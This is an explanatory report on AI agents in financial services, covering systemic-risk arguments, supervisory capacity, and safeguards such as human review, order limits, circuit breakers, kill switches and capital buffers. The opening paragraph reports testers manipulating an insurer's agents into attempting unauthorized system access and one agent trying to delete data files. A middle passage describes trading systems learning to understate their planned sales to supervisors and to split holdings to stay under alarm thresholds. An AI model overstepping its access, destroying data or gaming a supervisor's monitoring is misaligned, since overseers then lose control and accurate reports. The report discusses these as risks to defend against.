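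DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that tested its AI agents before using them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The case supports testing agents in a closed environment first, though it can't show how often agents elsewhere would behave this way.

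During the consultation, the financial industry asked the FSB to keep the practices flexible. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) argued that regulators shouldn't turn the practices or the examples into detailed rules. Better Markets worried that companies free to choose among the practices might pick the ones they already follow and call that responsible. It asked national authorities to turn the practices into firm expectations, and the FSB to review them at least every two years.

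Better Markets' more important objection is that individual firms' practices can't control a risk that comes from all of them together. A bank can test its own agent thoroughly without learning that a hundred others will sell at the same price. The group cites the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, in which it says algorithmic selling led to about $19.3 billion of forced sales. That crash followed an announcement of new American tariffs, and crypto exchanges close positions funded by borrowing under fixed rules, so the crash is better evidence about the dangers of borrowing than about AI. The objection still holds, because no firm can see its rivals' positions.

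### Can supervisors keep up?

Supervisors are short of staff as well as data. The FSB found that limited resources could make regular data collection harder. In the United States, Better Markets describes a sustained campaign to defund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, dismiss its staff and stop its examinations. If few examiners check the letters lenders send to refused applicants, the right to a truthful reason for refusal protects those applicants less.

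Authorities also work much more slowly than the systems they supervise. A survey every year or two can show that banks have begun to use agents, but it is too infrequent to help officials respond when those agents move deposits within hours. Officials would need current data on positions and payments, and would have to decide in advance how to act, including whether to halt trading across a whole market.

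AI could help with some of this work. The Bank of England uses it in forecasting, where it may help predict economic growth and which banks might get into trouble. The Bank is also exploring language models that extract data from documents and let supervisors ask questions in ordinary English. The OCC used AI to help prepare its November framework, and a person reviewed and approved the text. These uses mostly save time, and none gives software the power to discipline a bank or intervene in a market.

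Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who warned that AI could compress a crisis into minutes or hours, argue that authorities need to go further, with AI systems of their own, direct links to those of private firms, and emergency lending that begins automatically under set conditions. Through these links, a central bank could ask every large fund's system what it would do if bond prices fell by 2%. If 100 funds each planned to sell $200 million, the central bank would learn that $20 billion of bonds might reach the market at once. It could then ask again, using the lower price those sales would cause.

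The answers would be useful only if they matched what the systems later did. A fund might train its software to earn profits and avoid inquiries from the supervisor. The software could then learn that modest answers attract less attention, even if nobody at the fund intended this.

Private systems could also learn to anticipate the supervisor's software. Suppose that software raises an alarm when one fund owns more than 5% of a bond issue. A manager's trading system might learn to spread a 12% holding across three of the manager's funds, with 4% in each. This would not trigger the alarm, but all three funds would sell together in a crisis. In their 2022 paper, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann called this danger optimisation against the system.

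Automatic rescues create a similar problem. If a central bank always lends after prices fall by 7%, trading systems may learn to borrow more beforehand, because the help would arrive before their losses became ruinous. The central bank could keep the trigger secret or vary it, but funds that don't know whether help is coming are more likely to sell early, which is the panic the lending was meant to prevent.

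## Which safeguards would work, and at what cost?

The safeguards most likely to limit a market-wide failure are ones that firms set up in advance, such as extra capital and automatic selling rules that don't all trigger at once. Human approval can catch errors in individual loans, but it is too slow for trading, and reviewers often accept wrong advice from the AI. Trading halts can interrupt a crash, though researchers disagree about whether they also make one happen sooner. Most of the evidence comes from simulations or from markets with little AI in them.

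| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A wrong decision about one customer | Experiments on reviewers, with mixed results | Staff time and delay |
| Limits on an agent | A ruinous loss at one firm | Past failures such as Knight Capital's | Some sound trades blocked |
| Different models and suppliers | A faulty model or outage that hits many firms | Simulations | Duplicate systems |
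| Trading halts and kill switches | A crash already under way | A few halts in the US and China | Investors who need cash can't sell |
| Simpler models or more capital | Errors nobody foresaw | Bank failures in the 2007–2009 crisis | Less accurate models or dearer loans |

### Human approval

Suppose a lender's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends three minutes checking each one. The checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days. At $60 an hour, each check would cost $3, which even the $45 expected profit on the earlier $2,000 loan would cover. A trading agent that sends an order every millisecond, however, would send 180,000 orders in the three minutes a reviewer needs for one decision. In *Agents of change*, a speech to the ECB's Sintra forum, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely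 to be realistic".

Even with enough reviewers, many errors would get through because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which showing people a risk score didn't make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions, the score widened the racial gap in those decisions because people anchored on it.

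Loan officers may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many of these experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in the studies that also tested experts this way. Several of the others used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

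A bank's training and incentives affect whether its reviewers question the AI's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. A reviewer who is expected to spend three minutes on each file should clear 160 files in an eight-hour day. If the bank judges her on that number, an application that needs twenty minutes of checking will count against her.

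The lender could instead check a random 500 of the 10,000 decisions, which would take just over three reviewers. If a fault affects 1% of decisions and reviewers recognise half of the bad ones they see, they have about a 92% chance of spotting at least one that day. But most of the bad decisions would take effect unchecked, so the reviewers would need the power to stop the system. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that whoever oversees loan approvals be able to pause the system if they detect systematic bias.

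### Limits on what an agent may do

A firm can limit the size of an agent's orders, its daily losses or the accounts it may use. These limits can take effect within milliseconds. They also work even if nobody understands the agent, provided that separate software enforces them. An agent might misread or ignore a limit written in its instructions, but a separate gateway can still reject an oversized order. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because the firm hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.

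*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) argues that software could keep to such limits better than people do. It reports that 74% to 89% of retail traders lose money, and blames habits such as overconfidence and trading to win back losses. Coded limits don't guarantee a profit, but they make losses easier to contain.

A limit can also stop a sensible trade. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of shares and plans to offset the risk by selling index futures. If it reaches its daily limit after buying the shares, it can't sell the futures and is left exposed to the risk.

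Limits that protect each investor can hurt the market if they all trigger together. If a thousand agents each sell after a 15% loss, every client has a sensible safeguard, but the combined selling could push prices down further. This happened with portfolio insurance in October 1987, when funds with $60 billion to $90 billion of shares followed formulas that required them to sell as prices fell.

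### Varying the models or varying the selling rules

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), the independent researcher Kohli tested which kind of variety would help most by simulating AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The simulation used 20 American shares and their real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them when a client's savings fall 15% below their peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves, so the agents trade more on those days. The agents' orders move prices, which affect the next risk check.

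When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed the market down by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Older automated advisers with the same views reviewed each client once a month, on a staggered schedule, and caused a fall a little over half as large. Kohli then changed one feature at a time.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model suppliers instead of one dominant supplier | No measurable change |
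| Different risk rules for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading when their combined orders are large | 35% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Giving the agents more varied views helped little, because differences in view mostly lead agents to move money between shares. An agent that comes to prefer an airline to a bank sells the bank's shares and buys the airline's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, as the risk rules in the model make them do.

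This result depends partly on how Kohli built the model. Agents follow the same risk rules whichever supplier they use, so switching suppliers changes only their views. If real agents got their selling rules from the underlying language model, using more suppliers might vary the rules too.

Variety among suppliers helped when only one failed. When Kohli fed false bad news to a supplier with 80% of the agents, the market fell by up to 1.05%. It fell by 0.19% when the same news went to one of ten equal suppliers. When all suppliers received it, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many suppliers there were. Nagaraj and Lee argue that diversification can't remove the risk from a shared model, so firms and regulators must prevent it. Kohli agrees about prevention but would aim it mainly at rules that trigger together.

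Spreading trades out over time would restore some of the delay that people once provided. Human investors often hold an opinion for months without trading on it, while the AI agents in the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) acted strongly on their forecasts.

The delay can be costly for a client who is right to sell. If prices fall 2% a day for five days, a client who sells $100 of shares at the end of the first day gets $98, while one who sells a fifth of them at the end of each day gets about $94. Kohli found that the combined changes had no measurable average cost to clients, because slower trading also moves prices less. But estimates from alternative versions of the model ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of almost 3%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

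Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents added 8.6 percentage points to the 2020 fall. With the combined changes, they added about 2.5 points, though that estimate is very uncertain. They didn't deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its low.

These figures shouldn't be used as forecasts. The simulated agents follow rules and aren't language models, and no other investors in the model deliberately buy what they sell. There isn't yet enough data on real agents' trades to check the results. The model gives a good reason to examine how selling rules interact, but it can't show that regulators should stop worrying about dominant suppliers.

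The cap on agents' trading would also need someone to add up orders across competing firms. Kohli proposes that each firm submit only a total, with random noise added to protect clients. In the simulation, a cap based on these noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures, as long as the totals covered at least a million clients.

### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Under rules described by the SEC, American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither fall stops trading from 3:25 p.m. onward. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A halt gives buyers time to arrive and firms time to look for faulty software or raise cash.

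A rule that halts trading when prices fall too far can also give people a reason to sell sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund needs to raise $50 million today and the index is already down 6%. Without a halt rule, the fund might wait for prices to recover. If trading halts at 7%, it might sell immediately in case it can't sell later. Its sale brings the halt closer, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

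In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a theoretical model to show that as prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, trading rises sharply and prices swing more widely, which makes a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supports these predictions. Halts could make investors better or worse off overall.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the system the next day. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its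 interactions with price limits*, by Wong, Kong and Li, reports evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a threshold as they get close to it, although other studies of the same episode found none.

The American halts of March 2020, when trading stopped four times as the pandemic spread, seem to have gone better. The World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, prices steadied and selling pressure eased afterwards. It also found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation represents the exchanges that operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result.

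The gap between thresholds may explain some of the difference. After China's first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to hurry. The American thresholds are at least six points apart. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the theoretical model, told MIT Sloan that regulators had designed these systems "based largely on intuition and trial and error".

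### A kill switch for AI agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked, as a question for research, whether markets that use AI agents need a safeguard like a circuit breaker or a kill switch, which could restrict or halt trading everywhere at once if faulty models set off a crash. The speech followed years in which the Bank of England had insisted that existing rules were enough, Reuters reported (Seers, 2026). By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

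A switch that stopped only AI agents would let people keep trading, but it could worsen a shortage of buyers if the agents were buying more than they were selling. Suppose investors want to sell $10 billion of shares and buy $8 billion, and AI agents account for $5 billion of the selling. If the agents account for $2 billion of the buying, switching them off leaves $5 billion of sell orders and $6 billion of buy orders, which would probably steady the price. If they account for $6 billion of the buying, only $2 billion of buy orders remain, and the shortfall of buy orders grows from $2 billion to $3 billion.

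Whoever operates a switch that stops AI agents from trading would need to know which orders come from those agents and whether they are mostly buying or selling. Regulators don't have that information today. Halting all trading would avoid this problem, but it would also stop people who have done nothing wrong and need to sell.

Firms would also have to rehearse using a kill switch. When Knight Capital's staff tried to stop faulty orders by removing the software they thought was responsible, the faulty orders increased.

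### Simpler rules and more capital

Extra capital protects a lender whatever caused its losses. The lender in the earlier example must hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lends. After it lost $6.4 million of its $8 million of capital, the remaining $1.6 million could support only $20 million of loans. If it had started with $12 million, it would have had $5.6 million left, enough to support $70 million of loans.

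The extra $4 million costs the lender $240,000 a year, or $24 for each of its 10,000 loans, if shareholders expect to earn six percentage points more than the lender pays on borrowed money. The cost may be lower, because shareholders might accept a smaller return from a safer lender.

The Bank of England has recently given more weight to that cost. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank proposed cutting its benchmark for banks' main capital requirement from 14% to 13%, the first change since 2015, to make lending easier. In November 2026 the Bank said its completed capital review would support growth. The same report warned that AI-related connections between firms were making several risks more likely to strike at once. British banks have been resilient, so the cut may be reasonable, but it leaves them less protected against unforeseen errors.

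Regulators also have to choose how to calculate capital requirements. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without solving the physics of its flight. Haldane argued that there had been too few past crises to calibrate complicated capital rules, which weight each asset by its estimated risk. A simple ratio of capital to total assets had been a better guide than risk-weighted ratios to which large international banks failed in the 2007–2009 crisis.

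Banks can exploit a simple capital rule. If a bank must hold $5 of capital against every $100 of assets, it needs the same amount for government bonds paying 3% as for risky loans paying 9%, so the rule encourages it to make the loans. A risk-weighted rule removes that incentive but lets the bank hold less capital by underestimating risk, and AI could make it easier to find assets that are riskier than their official weights suggest. Regulators now apply both kinds of rule to large banks, which makes either one harder to exploit.

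The other objection is that simple rules predict less well, and for ordinary loans this is often true. Lenders have records of millions of borrowers, enough for a learned model to find patterns that a scorecard misses. Crises are too rare to provide that much data, so a lender can sensibly use a complex model to choose borrowers while its supervisor uses a simple rule to set its minimum capital. Requiring lenders to use simple models as well would make errors easier to find, but many firms relied on a short, public formula before 2008 and still made the same mistake.

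### Before a crisis and during one

Banks need to raise extra capital before a crisis, because investors are reluctant to supply it once losses are spreading. Advisers also need to vary their selling rules before a crash, because changing a million clients' limits during one would itself set off trades.

Arranging to replace a failed supplier or bank also takes time. Breeden suggested considering systems that would let one institution take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has been designed to do since 2022. She also raised the possibility of requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems. Either would cost money every year and might never be used.

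During a crisis, regulators can decide over a weekend to let banks use some of the capital they built up earlier. The lender in the example has $5.6 million of capital left, which would support about $47 million of loans if regulators required $12 of capital for every $100 lent, or $70 million if they lowered the requirement to $8. A lender can also pause a model that is misjudging borrowers and pass applications to its staff, if it still has enough people who know how to assess them. In a market crash as fast as the 2010 flash crash, which lasted 36 minutes, only automatic limits and halts could act in time.
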